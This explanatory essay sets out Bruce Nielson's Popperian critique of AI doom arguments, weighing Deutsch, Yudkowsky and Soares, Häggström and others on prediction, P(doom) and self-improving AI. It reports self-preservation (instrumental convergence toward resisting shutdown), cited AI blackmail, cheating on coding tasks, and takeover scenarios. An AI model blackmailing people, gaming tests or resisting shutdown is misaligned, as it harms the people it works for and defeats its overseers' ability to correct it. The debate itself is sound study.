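# Bruce Nielson's critical-rationalist case against AI doom arguments

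## Who Bruce Nielson is and the ideas he argues from

Bruce Nielson co-hosts *The Theory of Anything*, a podcast about knowledge, computation and minds, and criticises the idea that advanced AI will probably wipe out humanity. He argues from critical rationalism, the philosophy of Karl Popper (1902–1994). Popper held that knowledge grows by guessing and then eliminating errors through criticism and tests, never by proof or by generalising from observations. Nielson gets much of his understanding of Popper from David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who pioneered the theory of quantum computation and applied Popper's ideas to questions about what a mind is and what it can do.

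The AI doom argument is that AI will exceed human abilities, have goals that conflict with human survival, and therefore probably kill or permanently disempower humanity. Readers of Deutsch raise several objections to this argument, but Nielson does not make all of them. He also disagrees with his allies about some of the ideas those objections depend on.

### From an essay to a podcast

In 2012 Deutsch published "Creative Blocks", an essay on why nobody had yet built a thinking machine. He argued that the laws of physics permit one, but that nobody has a good theory of how minds create explanations, and that faster computers won't supply it. In *The Theory of Anything*, Nielson credits the essay with sending him back to university. According to the Christian Transhumanist Association's *Critical Rationalism & Religion with Bruce Nielson and Peter Johansen*, he is a lifelong Latter-day Saint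 and former Mormon blogger who took a master's degree in machine learning at Georgia Tech to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI commonly means a system that matches people at most intellectual work. Deutsch uses the term more narrowly, for a program that can create explanations as people do, and much of the disagreement about AI risk depends on which definition a speaker is using.

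In September 2018 Nielson was posting in *Interesting Article* (2018), a thread about AI in an online group for readers of Popper and Deutsch. Another member there thought AI seemed "a long way off". The podcast started in 2020. His co-host, Peter Johansen, founded a Facebook group devoted to Deutsch, and Nielson and Johansen (2020), in *The Theory of Anything*, promise "special emphasis on intelligence" and the search for AGI. Most episodes are about something else, from evolution to jazz. Three deal directly with AI risk or with the control of AI:

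- Episode 49, "AGI Alignment and Safety". My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Theory of Anything* gives its date as 1 August 2022. It takes off from Elon Musk's remark that with AI "we are summoning the demon".
- Episode 108, "AI and Obedience", a conversation with Dan Gish about large language models, which Nielson and Johansen released on 27 May 2025.
- Episode 139, "The Rational Doomers", from spring 2026, on why belief in an imminent AI apocalypse is so popular among people who think of themselves as especially rational.

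According to its show notes, episode 139 of *The Theory of Anything* was "entirely unplanned". Nielson and Johansen had begun recording a different episode, wandered on to doomers and enjoyed the topic enough to keep going. It would be a mistake to treat the episode as Nielson's considered case against AI doom. The notes are also mostly questions, and because they carry no byline, the wording may be Johansen's. Nielson has worked out his views on knowledge, universality and probability at far greater length, and those views determine which objections to AI doom he can consistently make.

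### Popper's theory of knowledge

Popper described the growth of knowledge as a cycle. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972) he wrote it as a formula:

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

Someone has a problem (P₁) and guesses at a solution, the "tentative theory" (TT). Criticism and tests then expose what is wrong with the guess, a step Popper called "error elimination" (EE). This leads to a new, usually deeper problem (P₂).

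For example, by the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's theory of gravity. Urbain Le Verrier guessed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet had to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the spot and found Neptune within a degree of it. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, close to the Sun, which he named Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades and never found it. That made Mercury's orbit a harder problem, which Einstein solved in 1915 with a theory that replaced Newton's.

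Proposing that Neptune existed was a respectable way to repair Newton's theory because it predicted where astronomers would find the planet, which gave them a new test the theory could fail. Proposing an undetectable planet would also have saved the theory, but would have predicted nothing they could check. Nielson separates these cases with a rule he calls "Popper's ratchet", which allows a theory to be repaired only by making it more testable.

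No one in the story reads a theory off the data. Inductivism is the view that people do get theories that way. *The Case for a Critical Rationalist Approach to AGI* describes induction as generalising or extrapolating from repeated experience, on some assumption such as "the future will resemble the past". Popper thought this was impossible, partly because no number of white swans logically implies that all swans are white, though one black swan contradicts it. He also thought that observation can't come first, because without a problem or an expectation there is nothing to look for. He used to tell his students to take pencil and paper and observe, and they would ask him what they were supposed to observe.

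Deutsch developed the point in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) using Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken. A farmer feeds the chicken every day, the chicken concludes that he always will, and one day he wrings its neck. Deutsch goes further than the usual moral, that extrapolation is risky. He thinks the chicken could extrapolate only because it had already guessed at an explanation, that the farmer was kind. If it had guessed that he was fattening it for slaughter, the same feedings would have led it to predict the opposite. Nielson finds the same lesson in an argument by Tom Mitchell, the author of a machine learning textbook, that learning without any prior bias is futile.

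Many philosophers think Popper went too far. A critic at Econlib writes that everyone agrees people are fallible, and that Popper's distinctive claim is the much stronger one that nobody ever has any reason to believe a scientific theory is true. On that view, nobody would have more reason to think AI safe than to think it deadly, which would be awkward for both sides of the AI debate. Nielson reads Popper more mildly. In July 2023 he devoted a three-hour episode to defending "corroboration", Popper's word for the standing a theory earns by surviving severe tests, and one of his blog posts is titled "There is Nothing Wrong with the Language of Support".

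### Universal explainers

Deutsch's most relevant addition is his claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans are universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle come to understand anything that can be understood.

He models the idea on computers. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that a single machine, given the right program and enough time and memory, can carry out any computation that any other such machine can. A laptop can therefore do every kind of calculation a supercomputer can, though it is slower and has less storage. Deutsch holds that human minds crossed a similar threshold for explanations. If an alien or an AI understood something, its understanding would be a process in its brain or circuits. That process would be a computation, which a human brain could also carry out given enough time and notebooks. Anything still beyond human understanding would be beyond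 explanation altogether, and Deutsch regards belief in such things as belief in the supernatural.

The weak step in Deutsch's argument is from computing to understanding. A patient clerk could work through a chess program by hand and play superbly without learning anything about chess. Deutsch needs people to be able to understand any explanation, but Turing's result guarantees only that they could execute it. The claim also doesn't cover speed. Two universal explainers may be able to understand exactly the same things, even if one needs a century for what the other does in a morning.

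Nielson accepts explanatory universality but disputes some of the conclusions others draw from it. In his notes to two episodes from the summer of 2022, carried by My Podcast Data, he rejects the idea, common among Deutsch's fans, that genes play no role in a universal explainer's personality. He points out that Deutsch never said this, and lists ways genes could shape ideas without breaking universality. He also argues that dreams, insanity and severe mental disability prove that a person can reason to a degree without being a universal explainer. In early 2023 he spent three episodes on a dispute between the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Brett Hall, a prominent expositor of Deutsch. Hall holds that universality makes everyone equally intelligent, so people differ only in their interests. Nielson gave the strongest version of Hall's theory he could and then criticised it.

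His concession about partial reasoners matters for AI because, if something can reason without being universal, a machine might plan and act competently while falling well short of being a person in Deutsch's sense. Arguments about what a person would do with a bad goal would then not obviously apply to it.

### The AI doom argument, premise by premise

The best-known statements of the argument are the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked whether superhuman AI would kill everyone, Soares said yes, if people build it with anything like modern methods and with as little understanding of AI as they have now. The argument has four parts.

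1. Superhuman AI is coming, perhaps suddenly. A *superintelligence* is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and many writers expect it to be fast because AI would be improving AI. Deutsch's universality claim tells against this premise, since it implies that an AI could outdo people in speed and memory but never in what it is able to understand.
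2. Its goals need not be ours. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Some critical rationalists reply that a mind able to criticise every idea could also criticise its own goals.
3. Almost any goal gives it reason to take resources and to resist being stopped. This is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as survival and resources. A machine that wants to prove theorems and a machine that wants to make paperclips both need electricity, and neither can finish if someone switches it off. The reply about self-criticism bears on this premise too, because an agent that might abandon its goal tomorrow has less reason to defend it today.
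4. So catastrophe is likely. Deutsch objects to the word "likely". According to *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, a forum post about a talk he gave to the Oxford Transhumanists, he argued that people are ignorant of the possible outcomes and of the options they will have along the way, so that calculations of expected utility can't apply to the future. (The group's previous speaker had been Yudkowsky.)

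Bostrom's orthogonality thesis establishes only that a brilliant mind with a terrible goal is possible, not that engineers will build one. Soares fills the gap by arguing that people don't understand the systems they are making. A critic who refuted the thesis as a general truth about minds would still have to answer Soares, whose argument requires only that the particular systems companies build will end up with bad goals and keep them long enough to do harm.

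### Nielson against the "CritRats"

Some readers have rejected AI doom arguments because of Deutsch's books. The Effective Altruism Forum post *why i no longer find rationalist ai safety arguments* describes how Deutsch's work on universality, creativity and knowledge changed the mind of a writer who had been convinced for about a decade that AI was humanity's greatest threat. The writer now thinks the AI safety case rests on mistaken philosophy.

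Nielson argues as a critical rationalist, but he contends that the critical rationalists who gather on X, whom he calls "CritRats", have drifted from what Popper meant. In episode 130, "The 'Pseudo Deutsch Theory of Knowledge'", he compares their popular theories of knowledge with what Deutsch has actually said. Episode 138 traces part of the drift to Deutsch himself. Nielson and Johansen list the points of divergence: verisimilitude (the idea that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another), the line between testable and untestable theories, the relative weight of tests and of criticism in general, and the meaning of "refutation". Nielson grants that Deutsch was trying to solve real problems in Popper and sometimes improved on him, but he thinks Deutsch also introduced new problems.

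The point about tests and criticism matters most for AI. Popper built his theory around empirical tests, and Deutsch extended it to the criticism of all kinds of ideas. Nielson worries about how people use that freedom. In September 2024 he described a "Crit Rat Loophole" that lets critical rationalists declare any theory they favour the "best theory" after hardly criticising it. He blamed one of Popper's own chapters for leaving the loophole open. People who dismiss AI doom can use it too. Nobody has yet tested the claim that an AGI would be a person much like us, and calling it the best available explanation doesn't change that.

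Nielson's longest disagreement with Deutsch is about where knowledge comes from. Deutsch defines knowledge, roughly, as adapted information that causes itself to remain so, and he recognises two sources of it: biological evolution and human minds. In a six-part series in early 2024, Nielson tested this "two sources hypothesis" against a program that evolves a way for a robot to walk. The resulting algorithm seems to fit the definition, yet Deutsch doesn't count it as knowledge. The immune system and animal learning raise the same difficulty. Nielson suggested applying the definition literally, developing a separate theory of everything that fits it, and then asking what remains unique to people. If he is right, critics can't dismiss today's AI simply by saying that machines don't create knowledge.

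Like Nielson, others in the movement distinguish Popper from his followers. An episode of the podcast *Increments*, *What Does Critical Rationalism Get Wrong?*, covers the differences between Popper, Deutsch and "Deutsch's bulldogs", and its reference list includes one of Nielson's recordings. Its guest, Kasra, is much harsher than Nielson, and bets that Popper's theory of knowledge and Deutsch's extensions of it will always remain footnotes in philosophy.

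Nielson disagrees with Deutsch most sharply about probability. Deutsch has compared probability to the flat-earth approximation, which is useful for some purposes but false as an account of the world. Nielson interviewed him in December 2024 and later worked through the mathematics of his lecture "Physics Without Probability" in episode 134. He concluded that the argument doesn't work, and that Deutsch's own reasoning seems to imply that probability is nothing like a flat earth. He was unsure enough of this to end by asking anyone who understands the argument to tell him where he had gone wrong. After a Bayesian guest, Ivan Phillips, spent nearly three hours making the case for reasoning with probabilities, Nielson praised the explanation as the best he had seen but remained a Popperian. Because he rejects Deutsch's blanket argument against probability, he needs some other reason to reject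 a forecast that AI will probably kill everyone.

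## Can an AI catastrophe be predicted?

Popper left his followers an objection to forecasts of doom that needs no theory of probability. He aimed it at historicism, his word for the belief that history follows laws from which a social scientist can work out the future. Marx was his chief example. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the five steps he gave in his preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957):

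1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no scientific theory of historical development from which to make such predictions.
5. So historicists are attempting something impossible.

The argument depends mainly on step 2. Popper found this step convincing in itself, because people cannot "anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had understood how the internet would work, that understanding would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper admitted that this falls short of a logical proof. In *The Open Universe* (1982), he published a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, if a machine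 could work out on Monday the answer it will reach on Friday, it would already have the answer on Monday.

*Popper and the Course of History*, an article in Mises Wire, argues that Popper's case against predicting future knowledge succeeds only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now, then nobody has any of it yet, but it doesn't follow that there will be any. A professor can't show that his students will get questions wrong by pointing out that they don't know the answers they don't know. The critic would still expect many surprises, but as a conjecture about the world, which is all a Popperian should want.

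The remaining objection is weaker than a proof, but it is still a problem for forecasters. When discoveries could change an outcome, a forecast holds only if no unforeseen discovery does so. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation but could not have known what people would later learn about growing food. The objection applies strongly to the AI doom argument, which concerns a machine nobody yet knows how to build and methods of control nobody has yet found.

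### Prediction and prophecy

Popper thought social prediction was still possible. An economist, for example, can test a theory by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that science typically yields conditional predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and they know its present state. Human society is not isolated, stable or repetitive. Popper also thought a trend should not be treated as a law, because it can stop when the conditions behind it change. Even a well-measured trend, such as the recent acceleration of AI research, needs an explanation before anyone can project it forward.

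Deutsch turned this into a distinction between prediction, which follows from a good explanation, and prophecy, which claims knowledge that nobody can yet have. In *The Unknowable Future*, Zender quotes Deutsch's rule that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome", where new knowledge will shape events. The mention of probability matters because few people who fear AI claim certainty. On Deutsch's view, a forecast of a 20 per cent chance of doom is no better founded than a forecast of certain doom, because both depend on discoveries that are still unknown.

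Speaking to Joe Walker in *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch imagined someone in 1900 forecasting the world's energy supply. The forecaster would have left out nuclear power. Even if told it was coming, the forecaster might have concluded that fossil fuels would fade by mid-century and that the planet wouldn't warm. That would have been wrong too, because the forecaster would not have foreseen an environmental movement hostile to nuclear energy. Deutsch added that nobody can know in advance which parts of the future will be affected by human knowledge. Even a forecast of Mars's orbit assumes that nothing intervenes. Taken strictly, this makes every prediction conditional, so predictions about Mars and AI differ only in degree.

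Defenders of the doom argument often reply with an analogy to chess. A beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without foreseeing a single move, so perhaps people can know that a superintelligence would defeat them without knowing how. The analogy shows that people can sometimes predict a result without knowing the details. But chess has fixed rules, a fixed board and a long record of grandmasters beating beginners. Anyone who applies the analogy to AI assumes that the contest will happen, that the two sides will want incompatible things, and that nobody will learn anything beforehand that changes the outcome.

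In the notes to episode 139, Nielson and Johansen call the expectation of an AI apocalypse a "pessimistic assertion", treat it as one of several imagined apocalypses, and ask what assumptions lie behind it. They don't answer that question there, and they don't mention prophecy in their notes on AI. One possible answer, based on Popper's argument, is that doomers assume knowledge of how to build powerful AI will grow quickly while knowledge of how to control it will not. That could be true, but it is a guess about two kinds of future knowledge. Doom may attract people who prize rationality because many of them think a rational person should assign a probability to everything, and someone who has to assign one to the end of the world will seldom choose zero.

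### Popper's ratchet and a missed date

Nielson has much more to say about judging claims that nobody can yet test. In episode 82, he argues that everyone is tempted to rescue a favourite idea by making it vaguer, which Popper's ratchet forbids. In episode 93, he extends the rule to philosophical theories, which no experiment can refute, using a broader notion he calls "checkability". He calls blurring a theory "vague-maning" and describes it as "worse than dogmatism", which makes sense because a dogmatist at least makes a definite claim that others can attack.

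If someone claims that AI will kill everyone by 2030 and people are still alive in 2031, the claim is false. Replacing "by 2030" with "eventually" would make it untestable, because no date could count against it. Moving the date to 2035 would keep it testable, but if the only reason for the new date is that the old one passed, whoever made the claim has learned nothing. A better repair would explain the miss and use the explanation to make a new testable prediction, for instance that AI systems will be unable to do certain kinds of research until a specified obstacle is overcome. A missed date refutes one version of a doom theory but does not by itself make the theory more or less testable, and the replacement must still be judged by the ratchet.

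Popper complained that Marxists chose badly at this point. Marx expected socialism to arrive first in the most advanced capitalist country. When the revolution came in Russia instead, some Marxists credited Lenin's genius, although, as McDonough observes, the theory was supposed to make individual genius irrelevant.

Doom claims are also hard to test because nobody would survive to record the decisive observation. Any useful test has to come earlier, from what the theory implies about weaker systems. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of offering no such test. The three have a stake in the answer, since they run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, and they note that critics say the company will destroy the world. They ask that a theory of how training shapes an AI's motives make predictions about existing AIs.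 When a chatbot behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that its makers trained it to talk that way, whatever it wants. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning would let someone suspect a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone.

In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares cite six examples as evidence, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by an earlier Claude, and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They think a theory of "alien drives" predicts such behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are thoroughly human. By Popper's standards, this list can't settle the dispute. A test can decide between two theories only if they predict different results, and Barnett and colleagues never say what misbehaviour would have counted as alien.

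They also call the doom theory unfalsifiable, yet they treat the good conduct of chatbots in millions of daily conversations as direct evidence against it. They can hold both positions only by arguing that the theory did predict something and that Yudkowsky and Soares revised it when the prediction failed. The ratchet would support that charge, but the charge requires a record of what Yudkowsky and Soares predicted and when. The essay asserts that they failed to anticipate friendly language models but quotes no earlier prediction.

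A Popperian cannot take reassurance from a track record alone, either. Barnett and colleagues point out that language models became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as OpenAI released them, saw problems and fixed them. Without an explanation of why such fixes should keep working on systems able to resist them, extending that record to superintelligence repeats the mistake of Russell's chicken, which expected to be fed because it always had been. Their explanation is that power comes in degrees, and AI will pass through a stage at which, like Microsoft, it is hard to switch off but unable to conquer the world. People will have time to correct it then. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that lessons from that stage will carry over. They argue that engineers must get alignment right before an AI can kill everyone, and that it must then work the first time on an AI that can.

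### Putting a number on doom

Much of the argument about AI risk goes on in the currency of "P(doom)", a person's probability that AI will bring catastrophe. In November 2024 the podcaster Liron Shapira, who has feared AI since reading Yudkowsky in 2007, asked Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg of *Increments* for theirs in Doom Debates' *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?* (2024). Both refused. Chugg said his number would swing wildly from day to day and rest on a hunch he wouldn't bet on. Masrani has a principle against putting numbers on beliefs at all, and filed AI doom with the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse. (He does worry about autonomous weapons and face recognition.)

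When Shapira raised the example of asteroids, Chugg accepted the use of statistics because astronomers have counted asteroids and can explain how often they cross Earth's path. Nobody has a comparable model of geopolitics or AI, so a probability of nuclear war or AI doom has no such basis, even though it looks like the same kind of number. Masrani objected that such numbers lead people to make comparisons they shouldn't. Someone who weighs a 10 per cent AI risk against a one-in-a-million asteroid risk is comparing a feeling with an estimate based on observation.

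So Shapira stopped using numbers. He said he felt as if humanity was walking across a rickety bridge, and asked whether the bridge seemed solid to them. Masrani thought it did. Asked whether he would have said so on the worst evening of the Cuban missile crisis, he answered, "Not in that circumstance, no." When pressed about today, he said, "I don't think we're going to collapse."

In *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?* Masrani thus forecasts the future of civilisation while denying that anyone can calculate such a forecast. He can reasonably refuse false precision, but a belief that civilisation will survive depends on future knowledge as much as a belief that it will collapse, and it is still a prophecy without a percentage attached. In his answer about the missile crisis, he also concedes that people can rank dangers sensibly without a statistical model. Nielson, who doesn't accept Deutsch's general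 case against probability, has less reason than Masrani to object to the numbers as such. He could instead ask what explanation supports a particular number and what would change it.

### Does uncertainty make AI safe?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for a decade, thinks scepticism about forecasting easily goes too far. In Häggström (2026), *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, he argues against Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the same institute in Stockholm, rather than against Popper or Nielson. Hattiangadi argued that nobody can specify the operations by which machines would build machines smarter than people, because anyone who could would already have built them. She concluded that the prospect is speculation and that there is no rational basis for concern.

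Häggström replies that the argument isn't specific to AI. It would also rule out predictions about every other technology that doesn't yet exist, along with economists' forecasts of growth, which depend on new technology. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939 Szilard and Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. Häggström says their letter had no rational basis either by Hattiangadi's standard.

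Deutsch used nuclear power to show that people can't foresee technology, and Häggström uses it to show that they must sometimes try. The two views are compatible because what physicists could predict changed over time. In 1900 nobody could have predicted a nuclear bomb. By 1939 physicists had split uranium and could explain how a chain reaction might run through a large mass of it, so the letter to Roosevelt was a conditional prediction from a good explanation, which Popper and Deutsch both allow. The situation in 1933 is harder to classify, because Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction but knew of no element that would sustain one. Much of the disagreement over AI doom is about whether the theory of superintelligence is now closer to nuclear physics in 1900, 1933 or 1939.

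Popper's argument withstands Häggström's objection if people use it only to conclude that an AI catastrophe can't be predicted, but it fails if they go on to conclude that there is nothing to worry about. The blogger Scott Alexander called this step the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in a 2023 reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. If astronomers saw an alien starship approaching Earth, nobody could predict what would happen next, but that uncertainty would not reassure anyone.

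In an older post, Häggström called people who misuse Popper in this way "vulgopopperians". They know a little Popper and claim an asymmetry like the one in the swan example wherever it suits them, so that their opponents carry the whole burden of proof. Häggström had in mind two colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, who treated "superintelligence is out of reach this century" as the white-swan theory, to be believed until someone built a superintelligence. He observed that an opponent could just as well believe that superintelligence is within reach until someone demonstrated an insurmountable obstacle. He thought neither hypothesis should be believed by default.

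Dubhashi replied that he didn't worry about particle colliders making black holes either. Häggström answered that physicists had examined that danger and published strong arguments that it was negligible, whereas for AI there was only a hunch that it was. Häggström's complaint is close to Nielson's own about the "Crit Rat Loophole".

"It will be fine" is therefore also a prophecy, and Deutsch doesn't make it. In Sam Harris's *Finding Our Way*, he told Harris, "There's no guarantee that civilization or our species will survive". Bizcommunity reports that he uses the term "blind optimism" for proceeding as if bad outcomes won't happen.

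Doomers would do better to make their warning conditional than to lower their confidence. Soares already does this, since his warning applies if people build superhuman AI with anything like modern methods and today's understanding. This condition holds human knowledge fixed, so the unpredictability of future safety research doesn't count against the warning. People may well learn more, in which case the condition fails and the warning no longer applies, which is what Soares wants. This defense isn't open to Marx, who presented his prediction as a law. As McDonough notes, capitalists could read his books and change their ways, which undermined the prediction.

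The condition "anything like modern methods" is loose enough that, if a superintelligence turned out harmless, a doomer could say its makers had used different methods. Under the ratchet, Soares would have to say in advance which changes count. The condition also holds only human knowledge fixed, and a superintelligence would create knowledge of its own, possibly including new ideas about what to want. Soares therefore needs a good explanation of how such a system would choose its goals to get from the condition to the catastrophe. If he has one, his warning is a prediction in Deutsch's sense, and critics have to attack the explanation itself.

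### The principle of optimism

Deutsch's principle of optimism is that insufficient knowledge causes all evils. In Horgan's *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch adds that the knowledge is attainable. He reasons that if the laws of physics permit something, only a lack of knowledge can prevent people from achieving it. For example, disease and ageing are physical processes, so curing them is a matter of finding out how.

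In *The Bright Side*, Deutsch describes optimism as "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success". His example is a condemned prisoner who wins a reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk within a year. The prisoner reasons that a lot can happen in a year. The king might die, or the horse might talk. He might also escape, think of a trick, or persuade the king to repeal the law. He can't put odds on an idea he hasn't had yet, and he would be foolish to plan as though he will never have it. Deutsch says the same of saving civilisation. Calling the task hard doesn't mean that success is unlikely. Kennedy said the Moon landing would be hard, but he didn't think it would fail.

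None of this rules out an AI catastrophe. Deutsch writes that when people fail, it is because they "did not know enough, in time", and he accepts that the laws of physics may make it impossible to remove an evil with the time and resources available. If a civilisation learned to build AI before it learned to control it, and was destroyed as a result, that would fit the principle.

Deutsch nevertheless counts the precautionary principle, the rule of avoiding everything not known to be safe, as a form of pessimism. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he argues that standing still isn't safe either, since a society may already lack the knowledge or wealth to survive some danger it hasn't noticed. That is a good reason not to halt progress in general, but a much weaker reason not to delay one technology while research continues on everything else, including how to control that technology. The prisoner,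 too, began by securing a year's delay. Häggström adds that trial and error has worked because a crashed aeroplane leaves other inventors alive to improve the design, and a misaligned superintelligence might not. Popper's method also requires somebody to survive an error in order to eliminate it.

Opponents of delay can answer that building advanced AI may be the only way for engineers to learn to control it, and that a pause restrains only the developers who observe it. Deutsch's principle can't settle this dispute, because both sides agree that more knowledge is needed and disagree about how to get it soon enough. In Deutsch and Rees (2015), *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment*, the astronomer Martin Rees debated Deutsch and was optimistic about technology but pessimistic about politics. On that view, people might discover how to make AI safe and still fail to act on that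 knowledge.

Nielson and Johansen discussed the precautionary principle with six guests, including Masrani, in episode 59. According to their notes, the group asked whether the "good guys" should ignore it, whether the good guys always win, and why pessimism attracts so many people. The notes don't record Nielson's answers. When he interviewed Deutsch in episode 100, Nielson raised the practical problem underlying the dispute, which is how a critical rationalist should decide what to do when there is too little data for a severe test and the decision can't wait. His example was masks during the Covid pandemic.

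## Could AI improve itself far beyond human understanding?

Any warning about superintelligence needs an explanation of how ordinary AI would turn into it. The usual one goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work. A machine that did this work better than people could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the idea into a formula:

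rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of further progress

He calls the effort "optimization power" and the difficulty "recalcitrance". The formula is close to a definition, so a forecast of takeoff depends on assumptions about how the two quantities change.

Suppose a system starts with an ability of 1 and does all the research on its own improvement, so that its effort always equals its ability. Each year, its ability rises by its effort divided by the difficulty of the research. If difficulty stays at 1, ability doubles every year and reaches 1,024 after ten years. If each advance uses up easy ideas, so that difficulty rises in step with ability, the system gains 1 ÷ 1 in the first year, 2 ÷ 2 in the second and 1 every year after that, reaching only 11 after ten years. In calculus, with I for ability, the first case is dI/dt = I, which gives exponential growth, and the second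 is dI/dt = I/I = 1, which gives a straight line. If difficulty rises with the square of ability, the system is still below 5 after ten years.

All three systems improve themselves, but only one explodes. The outcome depends on how fast difficulty rises, and nobody has a good theory of that. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky quotes a 2010 review by Anders Sandberg, who found "a notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur. The economist Robin Hanson had already debated the idea with Yudkowsky in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. Hanson doubted that one system could race ahead of the rest of the world.

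### The universality objection

Bostrom's formula treats ability as one quantity that can grow without limit. Critical rationalists object that the capacity to understand has a limit. If humans are universal explainers, no mind can understand anything that humans couldn't, in principle, understand too. On this view, an AI that kept improving itself would become faster and more knowledgeable, but the gap in understanding between it and people would never be like the one between people and ants.

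In *David Deutsch* (January 2022), an interview for his podcast, Patel asked Deutsch to defend this. Deutsch answered that only speed and memory limit a brain, and people can add more of both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use it to speed up their own thinking. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some ideas may be as far beyond humans as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replied that any special hardware for having such ideas would itself be a computer. Engineers could build a device that sends the same signals and connect it to a human brain.

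*The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong by an advocate of this view, applies it to takeoff. It argues that an AI can't improve itself to a level of "knowledge creation potential" above the human one, because there is no such level, and concludes that AIs would be no more of a threat than evil humans are. Nielson gives no verdict on takeoff in his show notes, so that conclusion shouldn't be attributed to him.

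The conclusion doesn't follow from the premise. A thousand copies of a human-level AI, each running at a hundred times human speed, would do 100,000 person-years of thinking in a year, as much as 2,500 scientists do in forty-year careers. People could eventually understand all of it, but by then the copies would have moved on, and an evil human can't stay ahead of other people in that way.

Deutsch's answer about borrowing the faster computer works only in the long run. Patel objected in the interview that nobody can expand a human brain so easily. The order of events would also matter during a takeoff. If engineers learn to speed up AIs decades before they learn to speed up people, the two will be unequal until then.

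The LessWrong post has a better reply, that hardware speed isn't what holds thinkers back. People already don't use their brains' full computing power. They get stuck because they lack some piece of knowledge or because a bad idea blocks a good one. Popper's theory of knowledge supports this up to a point. Better hardware may make guessing a hundred times faster, but many tests won't speed up as much. If waiting for experiments takes up a tenth of a research project and machines do everything else a hundred times faster, the project goes about nine times faster. A thousand copies of one mind would also share its blind spots, which makes them worse critics of one another than a thousand different people would be.

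Nine times faster is still a lot, though, and testing slows progress least where tests are quick and inexpensive. A computer can check a mathematical proof in hours. Much AI research also consists of changing a program and running it again, although large training runs take months and are very expensive.

### Patel, Hall and equal intelligence

Nielson came to the question of speed through a dispute about why some people seem smarter than others. Two weeks before the interview, Patel had published "Contra David Deutsch on AI", an essay rejecting the universal explainer hypothesis because "it cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid". He asked why, if every healthy human brain is universal, more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people struggle to total a bank deposit slip.

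Deutsch told Patel that such a common deficit had to come from software, meaning ideas and interests, rather than hardware. He gave the example of Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he doesn't want to enough to go through learning it, not because anything in his brain prevents it. Patel then brought up identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that the cause might be something nobody has measured, such as how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and that twins might attract similar treatment.

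That may be so, but Nielson's ratchet forbids this kind of repair unless somebody says what the treatment is and how to look for it. Deutsch reasonably countered that the hardware theory offers no explanation either, only a correlation and the word "genes".

In episodes 53 to 55, Nielson criticises both Hall's theory of equal capacity and Patel's alternative, which he and Johansen call the "Hardware+Scaling hypothesis". This is roughly the idea that minds differ because brains do, and that more computing power makes a smarter mind. They credit Patel with admitting that his theory has problems, and after spending an episode criticising Hall's theory, they say they like it very much. If Patel is right, a company could reach superintelligence by buying more chips, whereas on Hall's theory extra chips would not make an AI brilliant.

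An experiment showing that some people learn faster than others would refute Hall's version of universality but not Deutsch's. Deutsch's version concerns what a mind can eventually learn, and Hall added a claim about how fast it learns. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a blog post, calls the step from one to the other a category mistake. By Nielson's standards, Hall still deserves some credit, because his theory is bolder and easier to test. But the takeoff argument needs only a difference in learning rates, so a critic who uses universality against it has to defend Hall's theory as well as Deutsch's.

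### Whether machine learning creates knowledge

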